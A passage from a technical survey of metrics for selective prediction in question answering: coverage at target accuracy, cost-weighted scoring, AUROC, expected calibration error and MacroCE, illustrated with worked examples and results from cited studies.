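| 90% | 6 | 28.8% | 0% |
| 95% | 12.67 | 25.7% | 0% |

Method B is better at every target up to 85.7%, the accuracy of its high group. Just above that, its coverage drops from 56% to zero, apart from lucky runs of correct answers among the first few. Readers would therefore choose Method B if a paper reported only coverage at 80%, but Method A if it reported only coverage at 90%. Because coverage can change this sharply between nearby targets, results at two or more targets are much more useful than a result at one.

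### Average and marginal accuracy

The target applies to the average accuracy of all the answers shown, so the least confident ones can be much less accurate. The accuracy of those answers is called the marginal accuracy.

Method B's high group has 480 right answers and 80 wrong ones. An 80% target allows 120 wrong answers for 480 right ones, 40 more than the group has. The system therefore adds about 61 answers from the low group, where only 27% are right. It then answers 62.1% of questions at exactly 80% accuracy, but about 44 of the 61 added answers are wrong.

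The same thing happens under an ideal ranking. Franc and colleagues proved that maximising coverage under a limit on average risk means accepting some answers whose own risk is above the limit, as long as safer answers keep the average within it. The cut-off for an individual answer's risk is therefore never below the target risk. For Method B, the target risk is 20% and the cut-off is 72.7%, the risk of an answer in its low group.

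A user who asks a single question may care more about the chance that its answer is right than about average accuracy. Average accuracy can also hide differences between kinds of question. When MaxProb had 80% accuracy on the pooled test sets of Kamath and colleagues, 92.45% of the answers it showed to SQuAD questions were right, compared with 58.00% of those to questions from the new domain.

### Putting a price on errors

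A scoring rule that penalizes errors instead determines whether each additional answer is worth giving. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 4 and an abstention scores 0. An answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − 4(1 − p), which is positive only if p is above 80%. The rule of Kalai and colleagues, with 0.8 points for an abstention, leads to the same decisions.

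This rule and the 80% accuracy target give different results, although both use the figure 80%. Under this rule, Method B would answer only the 56% of questions in its high group, because answers in the low group lose 2.6 points on average. The next table gives the scores for 1,000 questions.

| Method | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Score at that coverage | Coverage with the high group only | Score with the high group only |
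|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 37.7% | 0 | 24.8% | 208 |
| B | 62.1% | 0 | 56.0% | 160 |

At 80% accuracy, four right answers offset the penalty for one wrong answer, so a system that runs at its maximum coverage for the target scores no higher than one that never answers. The score also ranks the methods differently, with Method A ahead even though Method B has higher coverage at the target. An accuracy target makes sense when the requirement is about an average, as in a service contract. If each error does a known amount of harm, a score that sets the penalty to match that harm is the better guide.

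Both approaches can use the same confidence scores. Franc and colleagues showed that minimising cost, maximising coverage at a given risk and minimising risk at a given coverage all lead to accepting the answers least likely to be wrong, though the cut-off differs.

Whitehead and colleagues turned the rule of penalizing wrong answers into a measure called Effective Reliability. A right or partly right answer earns its accuracy score, a completely wrong one loses c points and an abstention scores 0. They introduced it partly because thresholds chosen on validation data lead to slightly different risks on test data, which makes the resulting coverages hard to compare. The scores below are for CLIP-ViL, per 100 questions. The selector is a second model trained to predict each answer's accuracy.

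| Cost of a wrong answer (c) | Always answering | MaxProb | Selector | Selector's coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.68 | 54.77 | 55.47 | 79.09% |
| 10 | −153.27 | 21.93 | 25.93 | 39.55% |
| 100 | −2,162.82 | 2.82 | 8.00 | 11.37% |

The best possible score is 70.01 at every error penalty c, because a perfect selector shows every answer that earns credit and no others. The gap between the selector's score and this maximum grows from about 15 points to 62 as the penalty rises. *Lost in Contrast* (2026) reports the measure at the same three penalties and notes that a system that always abstains scores 0, whereas its risk is undefined. The drawback is that someone has to choose c, and the choice matters a great deal.

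### Errors with different costs

A single price still treats every error alike. *UtilityBench* gives each question i its own cost of error, Lᵢ, and charges a fixed amount C for abstaining on an answerable question. With 1 point for a right answer, the system should answer when the probability of being right is at least:

(Lᵢ − C) / (1 + Lᵢ)

If abstaining carries no penalty, an error penalty of 4 gives the earlier confidence threshold of 80%. An error penalty of 1 on a film question lowers the threshold to 50%, and a penalty of 99 on a drug question raises it to 99%, so no single threshold suits both. The threshold also depends on the penalty for abstaining. At the benchmark's default of 2, the drug question needs 97% confidence, and the film question is worth answering at any confidence.

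Coverage at a target accuracy, like AURC, does not distinguish harmful errors from harmless ones. Both depend only on the sequence of right and wrong answers, which stays the same if a harmful error and a harmless one swap places.

Multiplying each error by its penalty leaves out the benefit of right answers, so it only partly solves the problem. In one of the paper's examples, one answer has a 10% chance of being right and an error penalty of 0.1, and another has a 90% chance and an error penalty of 1. The first has the lower expected penalty, 0.09 against 0.10, so a penalty-weighted AURC would rank it first. But its expected score is only 0.01, compared with 0.80 for the second.

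The benchmark has 15,000 questions, half answerable and half calling for a refusal. To estimate how much harm a wrong answer to each question would do, language models compared four questions at a time and picked the most and least harmful to get wrong. Their ranking of 1,500 questions had a correlation of 0.71 with a ranking by 25 human annotators. The harm estimates run from 0.07 to 105, with a median of 2.

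Among 20 models, higher accuracy did not reliably mean higher utility. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75.0% of the answerable questions correctly and Gemini 3.6 Flash 61.7%, but Gemini scored 0.82 on the benchmark's summary measure, which runs from 0 to 1, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.73. This is limited evidence about how much wrong answers reduce utility, because Gemini also refused 91.9% of the questions that called for a refusal, compared with 62.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and recognising such questions is a different task from selective answering. The comparison also used only each model's decision to answer or refuse, with no finer confidence score.

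### Accuracy at a fixed coverage

The inverse measure fixes coverage and reports accuracy. It suits an organisation with limited staff, such as a help desk that can handle half of its questions by hand and needs the system to answer the rest. It gives every method a value at every coverage level, so there is no sudden drop to zero. Method A's accuracy is 96% at 25% coverage and 72% at 50%, while Method B's is 86% at both.

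In *Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?*, Ye and Durrett (2021) used this form for a RoBERTa model trained on SQuAD and tested on three new domains. One of them, SQuAD-Adv, adds a misleading sentence to each passage. They measured the average word-overlap F1 of the answers shown, which needs no cut-off between right and wrong. They trained their calibrator on 500 examples from the new domain. Its inputs included estimates of how much each word contributed to the answer, obtained by masking words and observing how the model's output changed.

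| New domain | Method | F1 at 25% coverage | F1 at 50% | F1 at 75% | F1 at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD-Adv | MaxProb | 72.4 | 72.1 | 70.4 | 68.0 |
| SQuAD-Adv | Calibrator | 92.3 | 84.2 | 75.9 | 68.0 |
| TriviaQA | MaxProb | 82.1 | 76.3 | 71.0 | 62.1 |
| TriviaQA | Calibrator | 85.4 | 79.6 | 72.3 | 62.1 |
| HotpotQA | MaxProb | 79.7 | 75.9 | 72.2 | 66.3 |
| HotpotQA | Calibrator | 82.6 | 78.4 | 73.8 | 66.3 |

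The gap between the methods narrows as coverage rises, because both have the same F1 when they answer every question. On SQuAD-Adv, answering a quarter of the questions instead of all of them raises F1 by 24.3 points with the calibrator but only 4.4 points with MaxProb, so MaxProb's ranking is barely better than random on that dataset.

Ye and Durrett also report an AUC, which is the area under a curve of F1 against coverage, so higher is better, unlike with the AUC of Kamath and colleagues.

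### High targets and small samples

Each wrong answer must be offset by four right ones to reach 80% accuracy, nine to reach 90% and 99 to reach 99%. If a system's most confident answer is wrong, its coverage at a 99% target stays at zero until it has given at least 99 right answers.

A single grade can therefore change the result a lot. In the ten-answer example, coverage at 90% accuracy is 20%, but it rises to 50% if the third answer is regraded as correct.

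*Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* gives an example of this from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. Three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, trained on other material, had base accuracies of 57% to 59%. The target was 75%, so the maximum coverage (a / t) was about 77%. One version never reached the target. Another, whose training rewarded calibrated confidence, reached it on the validation questions at 1.7% coverage, with 17 of about 21 answers right. With the same threshold on the test questions, it got 13 of about 18 right, or 72.2%. One more right answer would have put it above the target. The third version, whose training rewarded a low AURC, had 78.9% accuracy at 3.0% coverage on both sets, but that is only about 38 answers per set.

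For 17 right answers out of 21, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 60% to 92%, so the validation result could not show whether the model's true accuracy at that threshold was above 75%. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) reports a risk of 1.9% at 17.3% coverage on 300 questions. The paper also reports that the model answered 52 questions, which implies that the risk comes from a single error and that a second error would have doubled it.

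Strict accuracy targets are much more informative when the test set is large. Whitehead and colleagues had about 106,000 test questions, so even MaxProb's 6.83% coverage at 1% risk was based on more than 7,000 answers. They also checked by hand the answers that were penalized 100 points each. Most were wrong, and rescoring the others changed the scores slightly but not the ranking of the methods.

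### Tied confidence scores

If many answers have the same confidence, a threshold has to accept all of them or none. Methods A and B have only two scores each, and their coverages of 37.7% and 62.1% are possible only if the system accepts a random part of the answers with the lower score. Without this random selection, coverage at 80% accuracy is 24.8% for Method A and 56.0% for Method B. The optimal strategy of Franc and colleagues accepts tied answers at random when it needs to, but a real system that did this might answer a question one day and decline it the next.

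Ties are common when a language model states its confidence as a number. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) examined six models that rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, mostly round numbers. Each model's most common value made up between 35.6% and 68.4% of its responses, so moving the threshold past that value changes coverage by that many percentage points.

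Suppose 100 of a model's 1,000 answers have a stated confidence of 100, and 90 of those are right. Another 500 have a stated confidence of 95, and 390 of those are right. The two groups together are exactly 80% right, so coverage at 80% accuracy is 60%. If five fewer of the 500 had been right, the combined accuracy would be 79.2% and coverage would fall by 50 points, to 10%.

A target accuracy can also be unreachable when answers tie for the highest confidence. The model that never reached 75% on MedQA was right on 66.6% of the answers to which it gave the maximum confidence of 1.0, and even the strictest threshold keeps all of these answers. Rescaling its confidence lowered the maximum to 0.62, but the same answers remained tied for the highest confidence, so their accuracy did not change.

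## AUROC: how well confidence separates right from wrong answers

AUROC measures only how well the abstention method ranks answers, while AURC and coverage at a target accuracy also depend on how many answers are right. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A perfect ranking scores 1 and random confidence scores about 0.5. Below 0.5, wrong answers tend to have higher confidence than right ones.

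The definition leads directly to a way of counting. Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, pair every right answer with every wrong one and give half credit for ties:

AUROC = (pairs with the right answer ranked higher + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

The ten-answer list used earlier has six right answers and four wrong ones, which makes 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The wrong answers are at ranks 3, 6, 9 and 10. Two right answers rank above the wrong answer at rank 3, four above the one at rank 6, and all six above those at ranks 9 and 10. That is 18 correctly ordered pairs out of 24, so AUROC is 0.75.

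AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the share of right answers accepted against the share of wrong answers accepted as the confidence threshold falls. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

For a method with only two confidence groups, let u be the share of right answers in the high group and v the share of wrong answers there. A random pair is correctly ordered with probability u(1 − v) and tied with probability uv + (1 − u)(1 − v). Adding the first to half the second gives:

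AUROC = (1 + u − v) / 2

Method A puts 40% of right answers and 2% of wrong ones in its high-confidence group, so its AUROC is 0.69. Method B puts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones in that group, so its AUROC is 0.80. Ties contribute 0.30 of Method A's score and 0.16 of Method B's.

### Does AUROC depend on base accuracy?

*Operadic consistency* (2026), which tests a confidence signal for language models, describes AUROC as "independent of base accuracy". *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to measures for image analysis, treats it as unaffected by how common each class is. This holds if the confidence scores of right answers keep the same distribution and those of wrong answers do too. A fall in base accuracy then changes the number of right and wrong answers, but not the chance that a random right answer outranks a random wrong one. If the model's accuracy fell from 60% to 30% and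 the groups kept their percentages, Methods A and B would still score 0.69 and 0.80.

Webb and Ting (2005), in *On the Application of ROC Analysis to Predict Classification Performance*, warned against relying on the premises when the inputs cause the class, or when a class contains subclasses whose frequencies change at different rates. Fawcett and Flach (2005), in *A Response to Webb and Ting's On the Application of ROC Analysis*, replied that the premises are reasonable when the class causes the inputs. For example, an infection causes fever and coughing. An epidemic raises the number of infected people, but each infected person has much the same symptoms as before, so a test based on symptoms keeps its AUROC.

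Question answering looks more like the situation that worried Webb and Ting, since a question's difficulty affects whether the model gets it right. Suppose a model gets 90% of easy questions and 30% of hard ones right, and an abstention method gives every easy question high confidence and every hard one low confidence. Suppose also that the new domain has fewer easy questions.

| Per 1,000 questions | Source domain | New domain |
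|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 500 | 100 |
| Base accuracy | 60% | 36% |
| Share of right answers with high confidence | 75% | 25% |
| Share of wrong answers with high confidence | 12.5% | 1.6% |
| AUROC | 0.81 | 0.62 |

The method treats each kind of question as before, and its high-confidence answers are still right 90% of the time. But AUROC falls because most right answers in the new domain are to hard questions, and the method's confidence scores don't separate these from wrong answers.

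A change in the mix of errors can break the second premise even if base accuracy stays the same. Suppose 80% of Method B's wrong answers are guesses and 20% are confusions between similar names. If 10% of the guesses and 60% of the confusions land in the high group, then 20% of all wrong answers land there. In a domain where half the errors are confusions, that share rises to 35% and AUROC drops from 0.80 to 0.73. So AUROC may hold steady in a new domain, but someone has to measure it there to find out.

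### A better model can have a lower AUROC

Traub and colleagues point out that AUROC does not measure how many answers are right, and they propose a measure that combines it with accuracy. At a target accuracy of 80%, a model with a base accuracy of 30% can answer at most 37.5% of questions, even with an AUROC of 1, while a model with a base accuracy of 90% can answer all of them with an AUROC of 0.5.

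Improving a model's answers can lower its AUROC. Suppose the model in the ten-answer example now gets its last-ranked question right, but with the same low confidence. Base accuracy rises from 60% to 70%, and AURC improves slightly, from 0.239 to 0.229. AUROC falls from 0.75 to 0.57, because an easily detected error has become a right answer at the bottom of the ranking.

Tan and colleagues compared a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with a version trained further to solve maths problems, and asked each to rate its confidence in its own solutions. The figures are averages over four maths benchmarks and one science benchmark. Selective accuracy is the accuracy of answers with a confidence of at least 0.5.

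| Model | Base accuracy | AUROC | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 65.0% | 0.674 | 67.6% |
| Trained on maths | 78.0% | 0.610 | 78.6% |

The original model separates its right and wrong answers better, but the other model would give a user more reliable answers. Almost all of the other model's advantage comes from its higher base accuracy, since abstaining adds less than three points to either model's accuracy.

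*Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (2020) goes further and argues that AUROCs for detecting errors can't be compared directly between models. Each model gets different questions wrong, so each score describes a different classification problem. The objection doesn't apply to comparing two abstention methods that rank the same model's answers.

### Equal AUROC, different coverage

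AUROC also gives every misordered pair the same weight. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, prove that swapping a wrong answer with a right one ranked just below it raises AUROC by the same amount anywhere in the list. In the ten-answer list, swapping ranks 3 and 4 adds 1/24, and so does swapping ranks 6 and 7. However, the first swap lowers AURC by 0.033 and the second by 0.017.

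Rankings with the same AUROC can therefore suit very different purposes. The next table compares three rankings of six right answers (R) and four wrong ones (W), each ordered from most to least confident. The first is the original list.

| Ranking | AUROC | AURC | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R R W R R W R R W W | 0.75 | 0.239 | 50% | 20% |
| W R R R R R R W W W | 0.75 | 0.358 | 70% | 0% |
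| R R R R W W R W W R | 0.75 | 0.204 | 50% | 40% |

The second ranking never reaches 90% accuracy because of a single confident error, yet it has the highest coverage at 80%. The third ranking has only correct answers at the top and a mix of right and wrong answers at the bottom, which suits a strict accuracy target. Traub and colleagues give a similar example with 20 predictions, in which two confidence scores have equal accuracy and equal AUROC but different AURCs. *Calibrated Top-1 Uncertainty estimates for classification by score based models* (2019) reports two scores with AUROCs of 0.79 and 0.78, although only one of them has a group of predictions with very high accuracy.

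This happens because AUROC depends on the difference u − v in the two-group formula, whereas reaching a target accuracy depends on the ratio u / v. A method that puts 10% of right answers and no wrong ones in its high group has an AUROC of 0.55, barely above chance. If its base accuracy is 60%, it can still answer 6% of questions without an error. Method A is a less extreme example. Its AUROC is well below Method B's, but only Method A can reach 90% accuracy.

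### Precision-recall area

Some papers report the area under the precision-recall curve instead. Here precision is the accuracy of the accepted answers, and recall is the share of all right answers that the system accepts. Average precision, a common estimate of this area, averages the accuracy at the rank of each right answer. It is 0.84 for the original ten-answer list, compared with about 0.60 for a random ranking, which scores roughly the base accuracy.

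McDermott and colleagues show that correcting a mistake near the top of the ranking raises this area more than correcting one near the bottom. They argue that the choice between this area and AUROC should depend on which mistakes matter, and they reject the widespread belief that this area is generally better when one class is rare. The two measures can still differ greatly when a class is rare. In a simulation with few positive cases, *Metrics reloaded* found an AUROC of 0.95 and an average precision of 0.32.

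A paper also has to state whether it treats right or wrong answers as the positive class. Switching the classes doesn't change AUROC if the confidence ranking is reversed too, but it can change the area under the precision-recall curve. Studies of error detection often treat wrong answers as positive, and *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (2019) notes that the precision-recall area can then rise simply because a model makes more errors.

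### Ranking and calibration in new domains

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) was an early test of both ranking and calibration in language models. The researchers trained a 52-billion-parameter model to predict, before answering, whether it would get a question right. They made the training labels by sampling 30 answers to each TriviaQA question, then tested the predictions on other tasks. For AUROC, they counted a question as known if more than half of its sampled answers were right, so the score applies to questions rather than individual answers.

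The table also gives the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome. Lower is better, and always predicting 50% scores 0.25. The last two columns are for a predictor trained on the first four tasks.

| Task | AUROC, trained on trivia only | Brier score | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
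| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA (story completion) | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K (maths word problems) | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

The predictor trained only on trivia had a higher AUROC on arithmetic questions than on trivia questions, but a much lower one on the other three tasks. Its calibration on the new tasks was often poor, and its predictions were mostly too low.

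Arithmetic is the clearest example of ranking transferring when calibration doesn't. Without any arithmetic training, AUROC was already 0.928, but the Brier score was more than four times as high as it was with that training. Neither ranking nor calibration transferred to LAMBADA, where the model gave uniformly low predictions and its Brier score was worse than that of a constant 50% prediction. The Brier score on GSM8K is less informative, because the model got most of those questions wrong and low predictions were enough for a decent score. Training on more tasks raised AUROC on GSM8K but turned underconfidence into overconfidence.

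A newer experiment by Tan and colleagues suggests a smaller loss. They trained a third version of their model to rate its confidence on maths problems, using a reward based on the Brier score. Its AUROC averaged 0.85 on the four maths benchmarks and was 0.76 on the science benchmark, where the version trained only to solve maths problems scored 0.60.

### When AUROC and selective measures disagree

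AUROC and measures of selective prediction often agree. In *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026), all three language models tested did worse than their base versions on AUROC and on two measures of selective prediction after training with a method called RLCR.

Function calling, in which a language model writes a command for another program, is a counterexample. A system can decline to run commands that are likely to be wrong. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*, Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026) compared confidence scores for eight models on ten test sets. One score was the probability of the whole command. A variant used only the parts that carry meaning, such as function names and values, and not required punctuation. A third, semantic entropy, measured how much meaning varied across ten sampled commands.

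They also calculated the prediction rejection ratio, which is the share of the possible reduction in errors that a score achieves when the system rejects up to a set percentage of outputs. The ratio is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random one. Normalised AURC runs from 0 for the best possible ranking to 1 for a random one. The results below are averages over the eight models on a set of 1,000 requests.

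| Confidence score | AUROC | Normalised AURC | Rejection ratio, up to 30% | Rejection ratio, up to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole command | 0.76 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Meaningful parts only | 0.78 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.45 |

Using only the meaningful parts improved the rejection ratio on all ten test sets at both limits. The median difference in AUROC between the two scores was negative on four sets, positive on four and zero on two, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Ye and colleagues explain that AUROC covers the whole ranking, whereas the rejection ratio depends only on the least confident outputs, where the system decides whether to abstain.

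This contrast is weaker than it looks. The rejection ratios are means over the eight models, while the AUROC differences are medians. Mean AUROC was equal or better on every set. The gains in rejection ratio were also small and untested, and the ten sets overlap, so they aren't ten independent confirmations.

Semantic entropy shows the reversal more clearly. On all eight test sets containing only requests that the available functions could satisfy, it had a lower mean AUROC than the probability of the whole command but a higher rejection ratio at the 30% limit. A likely reason is that the ten samples for a command often agree completely. Semantic entropy can't rank such commands against each other, which worsens its AUROC and AURC, but it can still identify the commands on which the samples disagree.

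## Expected calibration error

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between a system's confidence and its accuracy, so lower is better. A system is calibrated if its answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, and likewise at every other level. Unlike AURC, coverage at a target accuracy and AUROC, which use confidence only to rank answers, ECE depends on the confidence values themselves, which must be between 0 and 1.

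To estimate the gap, researchers sort answers into bins of similar confidence and compare each bin's mean confidence with its accuracy. For M bins, with n₁ answers in the first and N answers in all:

ECE = (n₁/N) × |accuracy₁ − confidence₁| + … + (n_M/N) × |accuracy_M − confidence_M|

Suppose the ten ranked answers used earlier have confidences of 0.98, 0.95, 0.92, 0.88, 0.82, 0.78, 0.70, 0.62, 0.55 and 0.45. The third, sixth, ninth and tenth are wrong. With bins 0.2 wide, the two lowest bins are empty.

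| Bin | Answers | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 5 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.055 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 3 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.010 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.100 |

ECE is the sum of the last column, 0.165. Confidence exceeds accuracy in every bin, so ECE equals the mean confidence of 76.5% minus the base accuracy of 60%, and a single bin would have given the same result.

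In *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) used ECE to test three language models on question answering and found them poorly calibrated. When asked which process produces oxygen and sugar, one of the models, T5, gave respiration a probability of 1.00 and photosynthesis 0.00. After further training to improve calibration, it gave photosynthesis 0.83.

### The choice of bins

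The bins above have equal width. The main alternative is bins with equal numbers of answers, also called equal-mass or adaptive bins. Five bins of two answers each would raise the ECE of the ten answers from 0.165 to 0.315, because errors in opposite directions cancel less in smaller bins.

Small bins also add noise. If a calibrated method gives 25 answers with 80% confidence, their accuracy will differ from 80% by about 6 points on average, by chance. ECE counts differences in either direction as error, so even a perfectly calibrated method scores above zero on a real test set. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) reports that bins with equal numbers of answers give less biased estimates than bins of equal width.

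On large question answering test sets, the choice between equal-width and equal-size bins may matter little. Si, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Re-Examining Calibration*, calculated ECE both ways for 16 combinations of model and dataset, and the results never differed by more than half a percentage point. *Does System One Transfer?* (2026) uses 15 equal-width bins, with equal-size bins as a check.

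Some versions compare accuracy with the midpoint of the bin instead of the mean confidence. This changes little when confidences are spread evenly within the bin, but language models often repeat the same round number. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026), another version of *Rescaling confidence*, found that Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on only 79% of the answers to which it gave a confidence of 100. The gap is 21 points, but using the midpoint of a bin from 0.9 to 1.0 would shrink it to 16, because the midpoint is 0.95.

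### Changing the numbers but not the order

Rescaling the confidences can change ECE, but it doesn't change AURC, coverage at a target accuracy or AUROC if the answers stay in the same order. The next table shows the ten confidences rescaled in two ways, then all replaced with the base accuracy.

| Confidences | ECE | AURC | Coverage at 80% accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.165 | 0.239 | 50% | 0.75 |
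| All squared | 0.139 | 0.239 | 50% | 0.75 |
| All halved | 0.218 | 0.239 | 50% | 0.75 |
| All set to 0.60 | 0 | 0.40 | 0% | 0.5 |

The last row has a perfect ECE because all ten answers fall into one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 60%. Its ranking is useless because no threshold can separate any of the answers.

Good calibration is therefore weak evidence of good ranking. If Method A gave its high group a confidence of 96.8% and its low group 47.9%, and Method B gave 85.7% and 27.3%, both would have an ECE of zero at 60% base accuracy, although their AUROCs are 0.69 and 0.80. These confidences would no longer be calibrated if base accuracy fell. The rescaling also has to be the same for every answer, because inflating confidences by different amounts in two domains can worsen the ranking of a pooled test set.

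Temperature scaling is the most common way to recalibrate a model. A model gives each candidate answer a raw score, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one number, the temperature, before that step. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more equal, which lowers the confidence of the top answer. Developers choose the temperature using held-out questions. Dividing by the temperature doesn't change which answer has the highest score, so accuracy stays the same.

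*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes temperature scaling as a rescaling that leaves AUROC unchanged. This holds with two candidates, because confidence depends only on the gap between their logits. With three or more, temperature scaling can reorder questions by confidence. Rabanser and Papernot give an example with logits of −2, −3 and −3 for one question and 0, −0.1 and −3 for another. At a temperature of 1, the first question has the higher confidence, 0.576 against 0.512. At a temperature of 3, the second question has the higher confidence, 0.428 against 0.411.

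They expect such reversals to be rare. *Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing* (2026) measured a larger effect in a set of classifiers, whose average AUROC fell from 0.841 to 0.789 at a temperature of about 15. That temperature is extreme, but the drop is a reason to measure AUROC again after temperature scaling.

### A low ECE in a new domain

Si and colleagues conducted the main question answering study of this problem. They used open-domain question answering, in which the system has to find its own evidence. A retriever picked ten Wikipedia passages for each question, and a BERT model extracted an answer from them. They trained the system on Natural Questions and also tested it on three other datasets, including HotpotQA. Exact-match accuracy was 35.2% on Natural Questions and 24.5% on HotpotQA.

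They compared several ways of assigning confidence to the same answers. One baseline gave every answer the same confidence, equal to the accuracy on held-out Natural Questions. Another gave a confidence of 1 to roughly the top third of answers and 0 to the rest.

Their own method based confidence on how consistent the model's answers were during training. They saved five copies of the model at different stages and counted how many gave the same answer as the final one. If the count was above a threshold, confidence was 1, and otherwise it was 0. For example, when asked who sang "You'll Be a Woman Soon" in *Pulp Fiction*, earlier copies gave the right answer, Urge Overkill, but the final one answered Neil Diamond, who sang the original. The final model's confidence in the wrong answer was 0.93. Temperature scaling lowered it to 0.58, and the consistency method set it to 0.

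The table gives ECE and their new measure, MacroCE, both multiplied by 100. Lower is better for both.

| Confidence | ECE, Natural Questions | ECE, HotpotQA | MacroCE, Natural Questions | MacroCE, HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own | 30.4 | 44.4 | 44.5 | 46.2 |
| Same for every answer | 2.0 | 11.3 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 1 for the top answers, 0 for the rest | 38.0 | 38.6 | 41.5 | 44.4 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.7 | 13.7 | 42.5 | 45.6 |
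| Consistency | 33.1 | 41.3 | 31.7 | 39.0 |

(The paper's main table prints 53.2 where this one has 41.5, but the two components in its appendix average 41.5.)

The constant confidence has the lowest ECE on both datasets, although it can't identify any wrong answers. The confidence was set to 35.75%, which is 11.25 points above the accuracy on HotpotQA, so its ECE there measures only the fall in accuracy.

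Temperature scaling did nearly as well on ECE, partly for the same reason. On HotpotQA it moved every confidence to between 0.1 and 0.5, close to the overall accuracy, with right and wrong answers mixed in the same bins.

### MacroCE

MacroCE drops the bins and measures the error of each confidence separately. A right answer should have a confidence of 1, so its error is one minus its confidence. A wrong answer should have a confidence of 0, so its error is the confidence itself. MacroCE averages the errors of right and wrong answers separately, then takes the mean of the two:

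MacroCE = ½ × (average error of right answers + average error of wrong answers)

In the ten-answer example, the averages are 0.175 and 0.675, so MacroCE is 0.425.

MacroCE averages the error separately over correct and wrong answers, so the larger group doesn't dominate. If a model gets 90% of questions right and gives every answer a confidence of 1, its average error over all answers is only 0.10. But its average error is 0 on the correct answers and 1 on the wrong ones, so its MacroCE is 0.50.

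Si and colleagues tested whether the measures depend on accuracy by resampling the Natural Questions results so that 10%, 50% or 90% of the answers were right. They chose the temperature on held-out data with the same accuracy.

| Accuracy | ECE before scaling | ECE after | MacroCE before | MacroCE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70.0 | 11.5 | 44.3 | 46.9 |
| 50% | 34.2 | 5.6 | 44.5 | 42.4 |
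| 90% | 8.0 | 9.1 | 45.3 | 47.8 |

Before temperature scaling, ECE ranged from 8 to 70 for the same model, while MacroCE changed by about one point. In a second test, the temperature was chosen on data where the model was 90% accurate and applied to data where it was 10% accurate. ECE rose from 7.2 to 80.5, while MacroCE rose only from 46.6 to 47.4.

They regard stability as a mark of a good measure. But MacroCE is stable in this test by construction, since resampling changes how many answers are right but not how confidence is distributed among the right answers or among the wrong ones. AUROC would be stable for the same reason. The jump in ECE correctly showed that confidences suited to a model with 90% accuracy were far too high at 10%.

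Despite its name, MacroCE is close to a ranking measure. It depends only on the difference between the average confidence of right answers and that of wrong answers, so adding 0.1 to every confidence leaves it unchanged. When all confidences are 0 or 1, as they are for the consistency method, MacroCE is exactly one minus AUROC. The method's AUROC was therefore 0.68 on Natural Questions and 0.61 on HotpotQA, so its ranking did get worse in the new domain.

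### The human study

Si and colleagues also tested whether confidence scores help people decide which answers to believe. Twenty annotators each judged the system's answers to 100 questions from Natural Questions, and 35% of those answers were right. Five annotators saw no confidence score, and three other groups of five saw the model's own confidence, the temperature-scaled confidence or the consistency score. F1 here combines the share of accepted answers that were right (precision) with the share of right answers that people accepted (recall).

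| Confidence shown | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Model's own | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.44 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Consistency | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.58 |

People did best with the consistency score, even though its ECE was much higher. They would have done even better, with an F1 of 0.64, if they had always followed it.

The study is small, and the difference between 0.54 and 0.58 comes from two groups of five people. It also used only questions from the source domain. The task was to accept or reject each answer, which suits a score that is always 0 or 1, and participants did not have to weigh the consequences of a mistake.

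### When the number itself matters

A person who sees a single answer has no other answers to rank it against. If the system states 90% confidence, that person can't use its AUROC to judge whether answers given at 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) argue in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that this makes AUROC less useful than calibration in deployment. They looked at the technical reports and model cards of nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found that none reported calibration.

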